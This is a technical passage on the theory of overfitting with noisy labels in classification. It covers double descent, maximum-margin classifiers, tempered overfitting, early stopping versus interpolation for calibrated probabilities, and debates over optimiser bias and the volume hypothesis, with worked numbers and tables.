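The rise and fall of the noise term around $p = n$ produces the peak in double descent. In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2020) trained ResNets of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with 15% label noise. Test error fell at first, rose to a peak around the width at which the networks could just fit the training labels, and then fell again.

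Double descent is a weaker property than benign overfitting, since the error can fall from its peak without coming close to the lowest possible value. In the last row of the table, the noise does almost no harm, but the model has learned almost nothing. It treats all 100,000 directions alike, so it spreads the signal as thinly as the noise. Benign overfitting needs both strong directions that hold the signal and weak ones that absorb the noise.

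### Why classification is more forgiving

Shrinking all the predictions of a regression model makes them wrong, but shrinking the scores of a two-class classifier leaves every predicted class unchanged. Suppose a model's score for a new example is $s x + c z$, where $x$ is the true signal and $z$ is unrelated noise, both Gaussian with variance 1. The correct class is the sign of $x$. The classifier then makes a mistake with probability

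$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{c}{s}$$

A regression model predicts $x$ accurately only if $s$ is close to 1 and $c$ is close to 0, whereas the classifier only needs $c/s$ to be small.

The earlier example has 1,000 training examples, one strong direction with variance 1, and weak directions with a total variance of 9,000, which shrink the strong weight to about a tenth of its proper size. For this example, the table compares regression on noiseless labels with a classifier that fits labels of $+1$ and $-1$ exactly, using approximations that hold for many weak directions. The error rates are for test examples with correct labels.

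| Weak directions | Regression error, as share of signal variance | Classification error | Classification error, 20% of training labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 81% | 3.7% | 6.4% |
| 100,000 | 82% | 28% | 35% |

With 10 million weak directions, the model is almost useless for regression but classifies more than 96% of new examples correctly. It still gets nearly 94% right after fitting a training set in which one in five labels is wrong. With 100,000 weak directions, the model retains the same amount of signal, but the noise is ten times as large.

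Muthukumar and colleagues (2021) compared regression and classification in overparameterised Gaussian models. They identified conditions under which the minimum-norm fit to the labels is also the maximum-margin classifier, according to *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion* (Liu and Xia, 2026). Liu and Xia describe classification as a balance between the signal that survives and the noise that contaminates it. They trained models on two groups of inputs, first separately and then together, and derived the regression and classification labels from the same underlying score. In one of their constructions, overfitting harms both tasks when the model is trained on either group alone. Training on both groups makes overfitting benign for classification, but it still harms regression.

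This advantage of classification has limits. Tsigler and colleagues studied minimum-norm classifiers on two classes with symmetric centres and some flipped labels. When the centres are very far apart, their upper bound on the error stops improving with distance, and overfitting is benign under the same conditions as in regression. They have no matching lower bound for flipped labels, so the true error might behave better than the upper bound.

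### Maximum-margin classifiers with wrong labels

Soudry and colleagues proved that when gradient descent minimises cross-entropy on separable data, the direction of a linear classifier approaches the maximum-margin direction. Until recently, results for the maximum-margin classifier trained on data with wrong labels covered only weak signals and restricted kinds of data. Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025) removed many of these restrictions in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*.

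In their model, the inputs of two equally common classes scatter around the centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and a share $\eta$ of the labels is flipped, both in training and in testing. No classifier can have an error below $\eta$ on such labels. In the simplest case, the scatter has variance 1 in each of $p$ directions. If $p$ is large enough compared with $n$ and the signal is not too weak, the maximum-margin classifier's error exceeds $\eta$ by at most a constant times

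$$\frac{1}{(1-2\eta)^2}\left(\frac{\eta n}{p} + \frac{1}{\|\mu\|^2} + \frac{p}{n\|\mu\|^4}\right)$$

The term $\eta n/p$ comes from fitting the flipped labels, and it has the same form as the noise term in regression, for the same reason. When $p$ is very large, the scatter of each training example is nearly at right angles to that of every other, so the classifier can fit a wrong label with little effect elsewhere. The maximum-margin classifier is then the same as the minimum-norm fit to the labels.

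Moving the class centres apart reduces the other two terms but not $\eta n/p$. With 1,000 examples, 100 million directions and no flipped labels, increasing $\|\mu\|$ from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the expression in brackets from 1.1 to 0.01 millionths. With 10% of the labels flipped, it falls only from 2.1 to 1.0 millionths. Under stricter assumptions, Hashimoto and colleagues also proved lower bounds that level off in the same way, so the levelling-off isn't merely due to a weakness in their proof.

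For Gaussian scatter and $p$ much larger than $n^2$, overfitting is benign exactly when the length of $\mu$ grows faster than $(p/n)^{1/4}$. Otherwise, the error stays above $\eta$ by a fixed amount. With the numbers above, $(p/n)^{1/4}$ is about 18, which is tiny compared with the typical distance of 10,000 between an example and its class centre, so the classes can overlap heavily along most directions. The requirement on $p$ is much harder to meet. With as many training examples as CIFAR-10 has, $p$ would have to be much larger than 2.5 billion.

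Hashimoto and colleagues left out the intercept, a constant that most practical classifiers add to the score. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term* (Kondo, 2025) includes it. The constant gives all training examples something in common, so they are slightly further from being at right angles to each other. If the scatter is the same in all directions, the conditions for benign overfitting don't change. For other kinds of scatter, the proof may need more directions, especially with flipped labels, although Kondo notes that this extra requirement may come from the method of proof.

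### When there are only a few times more parameters than examples

In *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022) consider a similar model in which $p$ is a fixed multiple of $n$. They argue that this is closer to practice, since a ResNet has about ten million parameters and ImageNet has about a million training photographs. In this model, the maximum-margin classifier's error still goes to zero as the sample grows, but only if there is no label noise.

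The proof uses the roughly $\eta n/2$ flipped examples from one class. A classifier that fits the training set puts all of them on the wrong side of its boundary, so their average is on the wrong side too. If the scatter has variance 1 in each direction, this average is about $\sqrt{2p/(\eta n)}$ from the true class centre, so the centre can be at most about that far onto the correct side. New examples scatter around the centre with a standard deviation of 1 in the direction of the boundary, so at least a fraction of about $\Phi\bigl(-\sqrt{2p/(\eta n)}\bigr)$ of them fall on the wrong side, where $\Phi$ is again the normal cumulative distribution function.

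This fraction doesn't shrink as the sample grows, but it can be very small. With 20% of labels flipped and twice as many parameters as examples, it is about four in a million. With ten times as many parameters as examples, it is practically zero. The theorem shows that overfitting is not benign in the strict sense, but not that the harm is large enough to notice. Wen and colleagues also proved that if training stops early, within a single pass through the data, the classifier's error can go to zero despite the flipped labels.

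### Two-layer networks

*The Interplay Between Implicit Bias and Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2021) brings the regression theory closer to deep learning by extending it to networks that have two layers but no nonlinear hidden units. Its assumptions about the data are mostly the same as for linear regression, including the use of effective ranks to describe the data.

Nonlinear hidden units make proofs harder. According to *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022), Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022) proved that two-layer networks can fit noisy labels and still come close to the best possible test error, but their proof covers only certain distributions and requires the number of examples to be at most of the order of the number of inputs to the network. CIFAR-10 doesn't meet this requirement, since it has 50,000 training photographs of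 3,072 numbers each. Wen and colleagues report that Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022) found a transition between harmless and harmful overfitting in two-layer convolutional networks, even without label noise.

Very wide networks of any depth may also overfit benignly, because they can behave almost like linear functions of their parameters during training, and the covariance of their features can have the long tail of weak directions that benign overfitting needs. But Bartlett and colleagues warn that their theorem does not apply to these networks, because it assumes that the inputs are mixtures of independent components, and the features of a wide network are not. They also call this linear description of networks somewhat unrealistic.

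### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Most of these proofs let the number of inputs grow with the number of examples. In practice, people usually collect more examples of the same kind of data, so Mallinar and colleagues kept the distribution fixed and asked what happens to the test error as $n$ grows. Besides benign overfitting, they distinguish two worse outcomes:

- Overfitting is tempered if the error settles above the best possible level but stays better than guessing.
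- It is catastrophic if a classifier ends up no better than guessing, or if the squared error of a regression model grows without limit.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new example the label of the most similar training example, is a simple case of tempered overfitting. If 20% of the training labels are flipped at random and the classes are otherwise clear-cut, the nearest label is wrong 20% of the time, however many training examples there are. If the classifier instead takes a majority vote among several neighbours, and their number grows slowly with the training set, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones and the error approaches the best possible.

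Mallinar and colleagues then analyzed kernel regression, which predicts a number by weighting the training labels according to how similar their inputs are to the new input. It is equivalent to minimum-norm linear regression on a usually infinite list of features. If the variances of these features fall like $i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, the test error approaches $\alpha\sigma^2$, so fitting the noise adds $(\alpha-1)\sigma^2$. This added error remains because the effective rank $r_k$ is about $k/(\alpha-1)$, which reaches $bn$ only when $k$ is a fixed share of $n$, so $k/n$ never goes to zero.

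For the Laplace kernel, in which similarity falls exponentially with distance, $\alpha = 1 + 1/d$ on $d$-dimensional data. The added error is $0.5\sigma^2$ in two dimensions and $0.1\sigma^2$ in ten. The kernel that describes very wide networks with the usual hidden units behaves the same way. The variances for the smoother Gaussian kernel fall much faster, and its overfitting is catastrophic. A ridge penalty makes the fit benign, but the model then no longer interpolates. The derivation relies on approximations from statistical physics, and simulations agreed with it closely.

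### Real networks under label noise

To see which class real networks belong to, Mallinar and colleagues trained them without weight decay or dropout until they fitted every label, including those the researchers had flipped at random. In one task, a Wide ResNet had to tell animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10. Test error increased with the share of flipped labels. Larger training sets did not remove the increase, which settled at about one percentage point of test error for each extra percentage point of flipped labels. In this respect, the networks resembled the nearest-neighbour classifier.

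The pattern holds even when the task is easy. In another test, the correct label was the same for every input, so a three-layer network only had to learn that constant. After fitting even a small share of flipped labels, it made mistakes on new inputs no matter how large the training set was.

These results suggest that interpolation may often do little harm on standard image collections simply because few of the labels are wrong. If 1% of the training labels are wrong, a slope of one predicts about one extra percentage point of test error, which is easy to overlook. A network can therefore fit its training set completely and remain accurate even though its overfitting is tempered. The one-point figure is only a rough estimate, because mistakes in real labels are rarely random flips.

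When the researchers instead stopped training Wide ResNets at the best moment on a task with photographs of the digits 0 and 1, test error approached zero as the training set grew, even with many flipped labels. In a simpler experiment, a small network had to predict the constant 1 from labels with Gaussian noise of variance 1, so the lowest possible squared test error was also 1. Training and test error fell together until test error was close to 1. Once training error dropped below 1, the network could reduce it further only by fitting noise, and test error rose for the rest of the run.

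Classifying networks as tempered is an extrapolation, because all the data sets were of moderate size and no one can observe the error on an infinitely large one. Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether interpolating networks overfit benignly or catastrophically on other tasks.

### ImageNet and wider networks

Wen and colleagues tested whether overfitting does harm when no noise has been added to the data. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet for 500 epochs instead of the usual 90, and an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200. They call overfitting benign if validation performance doesn't get worse as the network fits more of its training data. This definition is easier to test than the usual one, but also easier to satisfy. By this standard, overfitting was benign on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, where validation performance peaked in the middle of training.

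However, they judged this by the loss, which may rise because the model grows more confident, not because it makes more mistakes. Zhang and colleagues' 2017 run without regularisers is better evidence that overfitting also harms accuracy on ImageNet, since accuracy fell by more than three percentage points from its peak.

Wen and colleagues suspect that two differences between the collections are responsible. ImageNet contains mislabelled photographs and photographs that show several objects but have one label. It also has far more photographs for a similar number of parameters. Ten million parameters amount to about 10 per ImageNet photograph but 200 per CIFAR-10 photograph.

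They tested both explanations on CIFAR-10. When they flipped between 10 and 60% of the labels, validation accuracy first rose and then fell sharply as the network fitted the wrong labels, and the fall was steeper with more noise. They then fixed the noise at 20% and made the network up to four times as wide. The best accuracy during training hardly changed, but the accuracy at the end of training improved with width, especially among the narrower networks.

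The width result agrees with the linear theory, in which the same noise does less harm when there are more weak directions. But the theory is about directions in the data, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how these correspond to a network's parameters. Their lower bound is practically zero at ten parameters per example, so it can't explain a visible loss of accuracy on ImageNet. Widening the networks trained on flipped labels recovered only part of what stopping early would have saved.

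## What fitting noisy labels does to predicted probabilities

A classifier can fit noisy labels with little loss of accuracy and still give badly wrong probabilities. Suppose that 10% of all labels are wrong at random, in both training and test data, and that a maximum-margin classifier comes close to the lowest possible test error of 10%. As gradient descent continues to increase the norm of the classifier's weights, its ECE on test data approaches 10% and its test cross-entropy grows without limit.

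*Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues, 2020) shows that the minimum-norm fit to the labels can do well on both classification error and squared error, on classification error only, or on neither, depending on how the data vary in different directions. When it does well only on classification error, its squared error is close to that of always predicting zero. Whether overfitting is harmful therefore depends on how error is measured.

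### A linear model with unavoidable noise

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, compared accuracy with the quality of the probabilities. In their model, the inputs $x$ follow a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and true weights $w^*$ determine how likely each label is:

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x^\top w^*}}$$

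The true score $x^\top w^*$ has standard deviation $\|w^*\|_\Sigma = \sqrt{w^{*\top}\Sigma w^*}$. Wu and colleagues assume this is bounded, so many inputs have a true probability well away from 0 and 1. Therefore, even a classifier with the true weights makes mistakes, and no linear boundary separates the classes in the whole population.

The training set is still separable if the inputs vary along at least $n$ directions, because the $n$ equations $x_i^\top w = y_i$ then almost surely have a solution.

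Wu and colleagues use the term "calibration error" for the average squared distance between the predicted and the true probability of each input. I.e., with $p_w(x)$ for the prediction and $p^*(x)$ for the truth,

$$C(w) = \text{average of}\ \bigl(p_w(x) - p^*(x)\bigr)^2$$

This is a stronger demand than ordinary calibration, which always answering 0.5 would satisfy here. The three measures are related by

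$$\text{excess classification error} \le 2\sqrt{C} \le \sqrt{2 \times \text{excess cross-entropy}}$$

where "excess" means the amount above the value for the true weights. An excess cross-entropy of 0.0002, for example, guarantees an excess classification error of at most two percentage points. The guarantee doesn't work in reverse, because classification error ignores the length of the weight vector.

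### Stopping at the right time

Wu and colleagues proved that, for every problem of this kind, gradient descent passes through a good classifier on its way to interpolation. If gradient descent starts from zero weights, uses a small constant learning rate $\eta$ and stops at the right step, the classifier's excess cross-entropy goes to zero as the training set grows. Its predicted probabilities then approach the true ones, and its accuracy approaches the best possible.

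The proof compares the weights $w_t$ after $t$ steps with any fixed weights $u$. If $\hat L$ is the training loss, then

$$\frac{\|w_t - u\|^2}{2\eta t} + \hat L(w_t) \le \hat L(u) + \frac{\|u\|^2}{2\eta t}$$

As long as the training loss of $w_t$ is at least that of $u$, $w_t$ stays within a distance $\|u\|$ of $u$, so its length is at most $2\|u\|$. Wu and colleagues stop training at the first step where the training loss falls to that of $u$. The classifier then fits the training data as well as $u$ does, but its weight vector is still short.

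Short weight vectors can't fit much noise. For all weight vectors up to length $W$, the training loss and the expected loss on new data differ by at most about $W\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of the inputs. The stopped classifier is therefore at most slightly worse than $u$ on new data. Wu and colleagues choose $u$ to be the true weights along the $k$ directions that contribute most to the true score, and let $k$ grow slowly with $n$.

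How fast the excess loss shrinks depends on the data. If the variance of the $i$th direction falls like $1/i^2$ and its contribution to the variance of the true score falls like $1/i^4$, the argument above gives a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, and a more refined argument gives $n^{-2/3}$, again ignoring logarithms.

### Training to convergence

Without early stopping, the weights grow without bound and their direction approaches the maximum-margin direction. The score of almost every new input then goes to plus or minus infinity, so its predicted probability goes to 0 or 1. If the true probability is $p$, the squared distance between the predicted and true probabilities is at least $\min(p, 1-p)^2$ in the limit. The average of this bound is positive, so $C$ stays above a positive constant.

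Cross-entropy goes to infinity because many new inputs still have a fixed chance of having the label whose predicted probability goes to zero, and the loss on each such label grows with the score. Neither argument uses the margin, and Wu and colleagues state the result for any sequence of weight vectors whose lengths go to infinity and whose directions converge.

They also ran a simulation with $n = 1{,}000$ examples and $d = 2{,}000$ inputs. The variance of input $i$ was $1/i^2$, the first 100 true weights were 1 and the rest were 0. The true score had a standard deviation of 1.28, and even the true weights misclassified about 29% of new examples. During training, cross-entropy and classification error on new data first fell close to their best values, then rose as gradient descent approached interpolation. In this example, fitting the noise therefore harmed accuracy as well as the predicted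 probabilities.

The simulation results are more encouraging than the theory at this sample size. Wu and colleagues' two bounds on the excess cross-entropy both exceed 0.3 when their unspecified constants are set to 1, whereas always predicting a probability of 0.5 gives an excess of only 0.13.

### What rescaling would repair

Temperature scaling could give the converged classifier finite weights again, but it can't change their direction. The table shows the effects of the weights' size and direction separately, using the true weights from the simulation. An imperfect direction here means the classifier's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the true scores, a value chosen for illustration.

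| Classifier | Classification error | Cross-entropy | ECE | Squared distance $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 29.0% | 0.559 | 0 | 0 |
| True direction, endless length | 29.0% | infinite | 29.0% | 0.100 |
| Imperfect direction, endless length | 33.8% | infinite | 33.8% | 0.148 |
| Imperfect direction, best length | 33.8% | 0.611 | about 0 | 0.022 |
| Always 0.5 | 50.0% | 0.693 | 0 | 0.060 |

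With infinitely large weights, even the true direction gives probabilities further from the true probabilities than always predicting 0.5. Rescaling the imperfect classifier makes its cross-entropy finite and almost removes its ECE, but its classification error stays at 33.8%. Its squared distance from the true probabilities is then 0.022, nearly all of which is grouping loss.

Rescaling can correct predicted probabilities more fully when overfitting is benign for accuracy. In the two-class model of Hashimoto and colleagues, overfitting is benign if the scatter changes the classifier's score by much less than the distance between the class centres does. Nearly all scores then have the correct sign and about the same size. If 10% of the labels are flipped, they distort almost entirely the scale of the scores, so one temperature can bring the confidence on nearly every input to about 0.9, which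 is also the true probability.

### How many examples interpolation needs

Wu and colleagues' second main result concerns classification error, which rescaling can't affect. They proved a lower bound on the excess error of *every* linear classifier that fits all the training labels, for problems in which only $k$ directions determine the label, the sample is large compared with $k$, and the total number of directions $d$ is about $n \ln n$.

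The proof starts with the part of the weight vector in the $k$ informative directions. Because the labels are noisy, this part alone misclassifies a fixed share of the training examples by a clear margin, whichever way it points. The weights in the uninformative directions have to correct those mistakes. If all directions are scaled to variance 1, the corrections take up a share of the weight vector's squared length of at least order $n/d$. This tilts the boundary away from the best one and adds a classification error of at least the same order.

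With $d$ at about $n \ln n$, the excess error is therefore at least of order $1/\ln n$. Wu and colleagues state a larger bound, $1/\sqrt{\ln n}$, but the last step of their proof replaces $1 - 1/\sqrt{1+x}$ with a multiple of $\sqrt{x}$ for small $x$, when it is close to $x/2$. Either bound supports their main conclusion that an interpolating classifier needs a number of examples that grows exponentially in $1/\varepsilon$ to get the excess error below $\varepsilon$. With the smaller bound, halving the excess error can require squaring the number of examples. Early-stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many examples in $1/\varepsilon$ under weak conditions.

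Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, found the same contrast for two Gaussian classes with randomly flipped labels. They proved a lower bound of order $n/d$ for every interpolating linear classifier, without assuming that only a few directions matter. They also showed that if the variances of the directions fall quickly, early stopping can be minimax-optimal, which means that no other method has a faster rate on the hardest problem of the class. For variances that fall like $1/i^2$, the excess error at the best stopping time shrinks like $n^{-2/3}$. Increasing the number of examples from 1,000 to a million then divides this error by 100, but only halves the bound for interpolating classifiers with $d \approx n\ln n$.

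In this model, a classifier can have optimal accuracy and still give wrong probabilities. If 10% of the labels are flipped, the true probability of a class never exceeds 0.9, but the output of a logistic model approaches 1 for inputs far from the boundary. Early stopping finds nearly the right boundary, but no weights can make the probabilities right everywhere. Wu and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the true probabilities follow a logistic model.

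### Why this does not contradict benign overfitting

Chatterji and Long (2020) proved in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime* that a maximum-margin classifier trained on noisy labels can come close to the best possible accuracy, even if an adversary chooses a limited share of the labels to corrupt. Hashimoto and colleagues later proved this for a much wider range of data. Both results rest on different assumptions from those that lead to an exponential number of examples, which is why they seem to conflict with that finding.

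| | Wu and colleagues | Buna and colleagues | Hashimoto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of noise | Logistic probabilities | Overlapping classes and flipped labels | Mainly flipped labels |
| Number of directions | About $n \ln n$ | At least a multiple of $n$ | Far more than $n^2$ for Gaussian scatter |
| Classifiers | All that interpolate | All that interpolate | Maximum-margin |
| Excess error | At least order $1/\ln n$ | At least order $n/d$ | At most order $n/d$, plus terms that shrink as the classes move apart |

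The ratio $n/d$ appears in all three, since $1/\ln n$ is its value when $d = n \ln n$. With 1,000 examples, $n \ln n$ is about 6,900 directions and the ratio is 0.14. With the same 1,000 examples and 100 million directions, the ratio is 0.00001, and the lower bound no longer rules out excellent accuracy. The exponential number of examples comes from letting the number of directions grow only slightly faster than the number of examples. Wu and colleagues say that their results don't contradict the earlier proofs.

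The lower bounds depend on the number of directions but not on their variances, because they have to hold for every interpolating classifier. The maximum-margin classifier may do much worse than these bounds if the variances fall quickly, as they do in Wu and colleagues' simulation, because the weak directions then have too little variance to absorb the noise. Wu and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that in this case its excess error stays above a constant however large the sample is.

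### Early stopping compared with a weight penalty

Early stopping works here because it limits the length of the weight vector, as weight decay does. Wu and colleagues compared gradient descent after $t$ steps with the solution under a penalty of strength $\lambda = 1/(\eta t)$. For any smooth convex loss, the early-stopped vector is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalised one, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees.

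With a single weight and one training example, early stopping and penalised training give fairly close scores. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$ stops the score at 3.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the matching number of gradient descent steps is 1,000, which gives a score of about 4.6, or 1.4 times as much. With many weights, an angle of 45 degrees could change accuracy a lot, so the general result doesn't make the two methods interchangeable. However, Wu and colleagues note that their guarantees for early stopping carry over easily to penalised training.

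On separable data, both methods approach the maximum-margin direction as the number of steps grows and the penalty shrinks. If every training example is a support vector, one can match each number of steps with a penalty so that the distance between the two weight vectors goes to zero, even though both vectors grow without limit. But Wu and colleagues constructed a data set of two examples for which the distance grows forever, no matter how one matches steps with penalties.

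A similar relation exists for other training algorithms. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) covers exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies the weights by factors instead of adding to them. The paper's error bounds for stopping this algorithm early closely resemble those for an explicit penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weights and their starting values.

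### An earlier theorem for shallow networks

Ji, Li and Telgarsky (2021) proved, in *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent*, that the predicted probabilities of an early-stopped network with one hidden layer approach the true ones as the number of examples, the width and the training time grow together. The network's cross-entropy and classification error also approach the lowest values that any function can reach. The proof assumes that the inputs are bounded and that gradient descent trains only the weights from the inputs to the hidden units, but the true probabilities can depend on the inputs in any way.

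Unlike the theorem of Wu and colleagues, this one doesn't require a correct logistic model, because a wide enough network can approximate any set of probabilities. It also gives a stopping rule that depends only on the sample size. But getting the excess cross-entropy down to 0.1 takes an enormous network. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the width must be about $10^8$ if one knows how far the weights should move from their starting values, and about $2 \times 10^{13}$ if one doesn't. The weights also stay so close to their random starting values that the hidden units hardly change. The theorem therefore leaves out feature learning, which is a large part of what image networks do.

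Ji and colleagues didn't prove that early stopping is necessary for such networks. Their only negative result is for data with a single input variable. If the labels are noisy, the excess error stays above a positive constant for any classifier that fits every label and doesn't change its prediction between neighbouring training examples with the same label.

For example, suppose the correct label is the same everywhere and 20% of the labels are flipped. A new input falls between two training examples with flipped labels 4% of the time, and there the classifier must predict the wrong label. If the test labels have the same noise, its error rate in those gaps rises from 20% to 80%, which adds 2.4 percentage points to the overall error rate. Mistakes between neighbours with different labels add more error. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that some interpolating methods improve as dimension increases.

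### How far the results reach in practice

The ideal stopping time usually depends on what one is trying to learn. Wu and colleagues set it by comparing the training loss with the loss of the true weights. Buna and colleagues stop when the weight vector is four times as long as the true one, and they call this stopping time "an existence result", not an algorithm ready for use. In practice, one has to choose the epoch using held-out data, and the proofs don't cover the extra error from that choice.

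Training may also stop too far from its endpoint for the endpoint to matter. In the earlier linear example with 1,000 training examples, 10 million weak directions and 20% flipped labels, the model has fitted every wrong label by the time its training scores reach 10, and its training loss is about 0.00005. Its scores on new examples are only about a twentieth as large, so its mean confidence on them is about 59%. If the test labels contain the same noise, it is right 76% of the time, so it is underconfident. Its training scores would have to reach about 37 for its mean confidence to match its accuracy, which would take gradient descent around $10^{16}$ steps at the logarithmic rate. Image networks don't seem to behave like this, since the ResNet of Mukhoti and colleagues was nearly certain about almost all of its test images.

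Curated image collections also differ from these models because they contain few wrong labels and most of their photographs clearly belong to one class. The true probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so an overtrained network's probabilities are close to the true ones except where it makes a mistake. In Wu and colleagues' model, making the true weights about eight times as long as in the simulation lowers the best possible error from 29% to 5.5%, and the smallest squared distance $C$ that endless training can reach from 0.100 to 0.015. Label noise is therefore probably a minor cause of overconfidence on collections such as CIFAR-10. The cross-entropy still rises there because of the network's own mistakes.

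With noisier image labels, the results are closer to the theory. In Ranjan and colleagues' noisiest version of CIFAR-10, a single network's test error also rose after the first few epochs, and temperature scaling can't undo that increase.

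## Competing explanations of good accuracy with little regularisation

Fitting every training label does not guarantee accuracy on new examples. Chiang, Ni and colleagues point out in the slides *Loss landscape is all you need* that a small convolutional network can have weights that classify a handful of training images perfectly but get all 10,000 test images wrong. Ordinary training almost never ends at such weights. Researchers disagree about why, and their explanations have different implications for confidence.

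### The optimiser selects good solutions

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, 2014) proposed that most of the weight settings that fit a large network to its training data "would horribly overfit", but that gradient descent steers towards one of low complexity. They didn't know how to measure this complexity, but suspected that it was related to the length of the weight vector.

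Their evidence was that test error kept falling as networks with one hidden layer grew beyond the size needed to fit every training label. Larger networks might have done better because they can represent more accurate functions. To test this, the researchers also relabelled the data with the predictions of a tiny network, which had 4 hidden units for handwritten digits and 16 for CIFAR-10. A small network could then represent the labels exactly, but larger ones still had lower test error. Randomly changing 5% of these labels caused no significant overfitting.

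A short calculation shows how extra units could help. Suppose a hidden unit has input weights $u$ and output weight $v$. Multiplying $u$ by a positive number and dividing $v$ by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged, and

$$\tfrac12\bigl(\|u\|^2 + v^2\bigr) \ge \|u\|\,|v|$$

with equality when $\|u\| = |v|$. A preference for short weight vectors is therefore a preference for functions with a small sum of $\|u\|\,|v|$ over all hidden units. The number of units does not appear in this measure, and adding units can only lower the smallest sum that fits the training labels.

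The maximum-margin theorem proves that gradient descent has a similar tendency in linear classifiers. For deep networks, the evidence is mostly experimental, and much of the debate concerns the random noise from training on small batches. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) removed this noise by computing every step from all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They used an 18-layer ResNet with weight decay and random crops and flips.

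| Training | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|
| Small batches, 300 epochs | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings | 75.42% |
| Full batch, 3,000 epochs and a gentler learning-rate schedule | 87.36% |
| The same, with a limit on the size of each gradient | 93.85% |
| The same, with a penalty on gradients and a higher learning rate | 95.68% |

Most of the original 20-point gap came from a failure to train properly. Longer training and the limit on gradients closed 18 points of it and brought the training loss to a level similar to that of small-batch training. Closing the last two points required the penalty, which adds to the loss a multiple of the average squared gradient length over small blocks of images. According to earlier theory, small-batch training has roughly this effect without an explicit penalty. The experiment therefore shows that the noise is unnecessary, but it doesn't show that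 the optimiser's preference for some solutions over others is unnecessary. Without random crops and flips, full-batch training reached 89.17%, compared with 90.07% for small batches with retuned settings.

The choice of optimiser may also matter less than Neyshabur and colleagues thought. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* compares 13 optimisers, two of which don't use gradients, on one convolutional network. All 13 produced networks that were far more accurate on new images than a linear model.

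If the optimiser does select good solutions, growing confidence could be a by-product of that selection. Neyshabur and colleagues incidentally tested part of this connection when they modified cross-entropy to give it a true minimum. Their loss was exactly zero once the true class's logit exceeded every other by 13. This made no noticeable difference to their results, so good accuracy doesn't require logits that grow forever. But with ten classes, a margin of 13 still means a confidence of about 99.998%, so the test doesn't show whether the networks would have been as accurate with calibrated logits.

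### Guessing weights at random

Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) fitted networks without an optimiser in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. Their "guess and check" method draws all the weights at random until a network fits every training image. This is practical only for tiny problems, so they used two classes, between 2 and 32 training images, and a LeNet with over 10,000 parameters. The guessed networks were about as accurate on new images as trained ones. The paper proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that good solutions take up far more of the space of possible weights than bad ones, so almost any method that fits the training data would find a good one.

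However, Chiang and colleagues compared guessed and trained networks only within groups that had similar training losses after rescaling the weights. They acknowledge in their slides that trained networks would do much better without this grouping. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a further problem with the starting weights, which Chiang and colleagues drew from between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. These large weights produce large logits, so the loss and gradients nearly vanish once the network classifies the training images correctly, and training practically stops.

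Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large starting weights, trained networks averaged 83.6% test accuracy, close to the guessed networks' 82.8%. With standard starting weights, the trained networks reached 96.3%. The guessed networks didn't improve, because rescaling a layer changes the size of their logits but not the predicted class.

Peleg and Hein also started gradient descent from guessed networks that already fitted every training image, and test accuracy improved in almost every case. This is evidence that training past zero error can reduce mistakes on new data, and it is more direct than the evidence from the long CIFAR-10 runs. It also suggests that the same pressure moves the decision boundary away from the training examples and raises confidence. A network that starts out too confident gets little of the benefit of moving the boundary.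 The tasks were tiny, though, and training on 16 digits leaves much more room to improve the boundary than training on 50,000 photographs does.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, studied somewhat larger training sets. They allowed each weight to be only +1 or −1, so volume could be measured by counting networks. They used a random walk to estimate how many of these networks fit all the training images and reach a given test accuracy. The walk flips a few weights at a time and increasingly avoids the accuracies it has already visited. Once it visits all accuracies about equally often, how strongly it has to avoid each one indicates how common that accuracy is. The longest run took 645 hours.

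The table gives results for the smallest network tested, which has about 76,000 weights. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among all networks that fit the training set.

| Training images | Digits: random | Digits: gradient descent | Clothing: random | Clothing: gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

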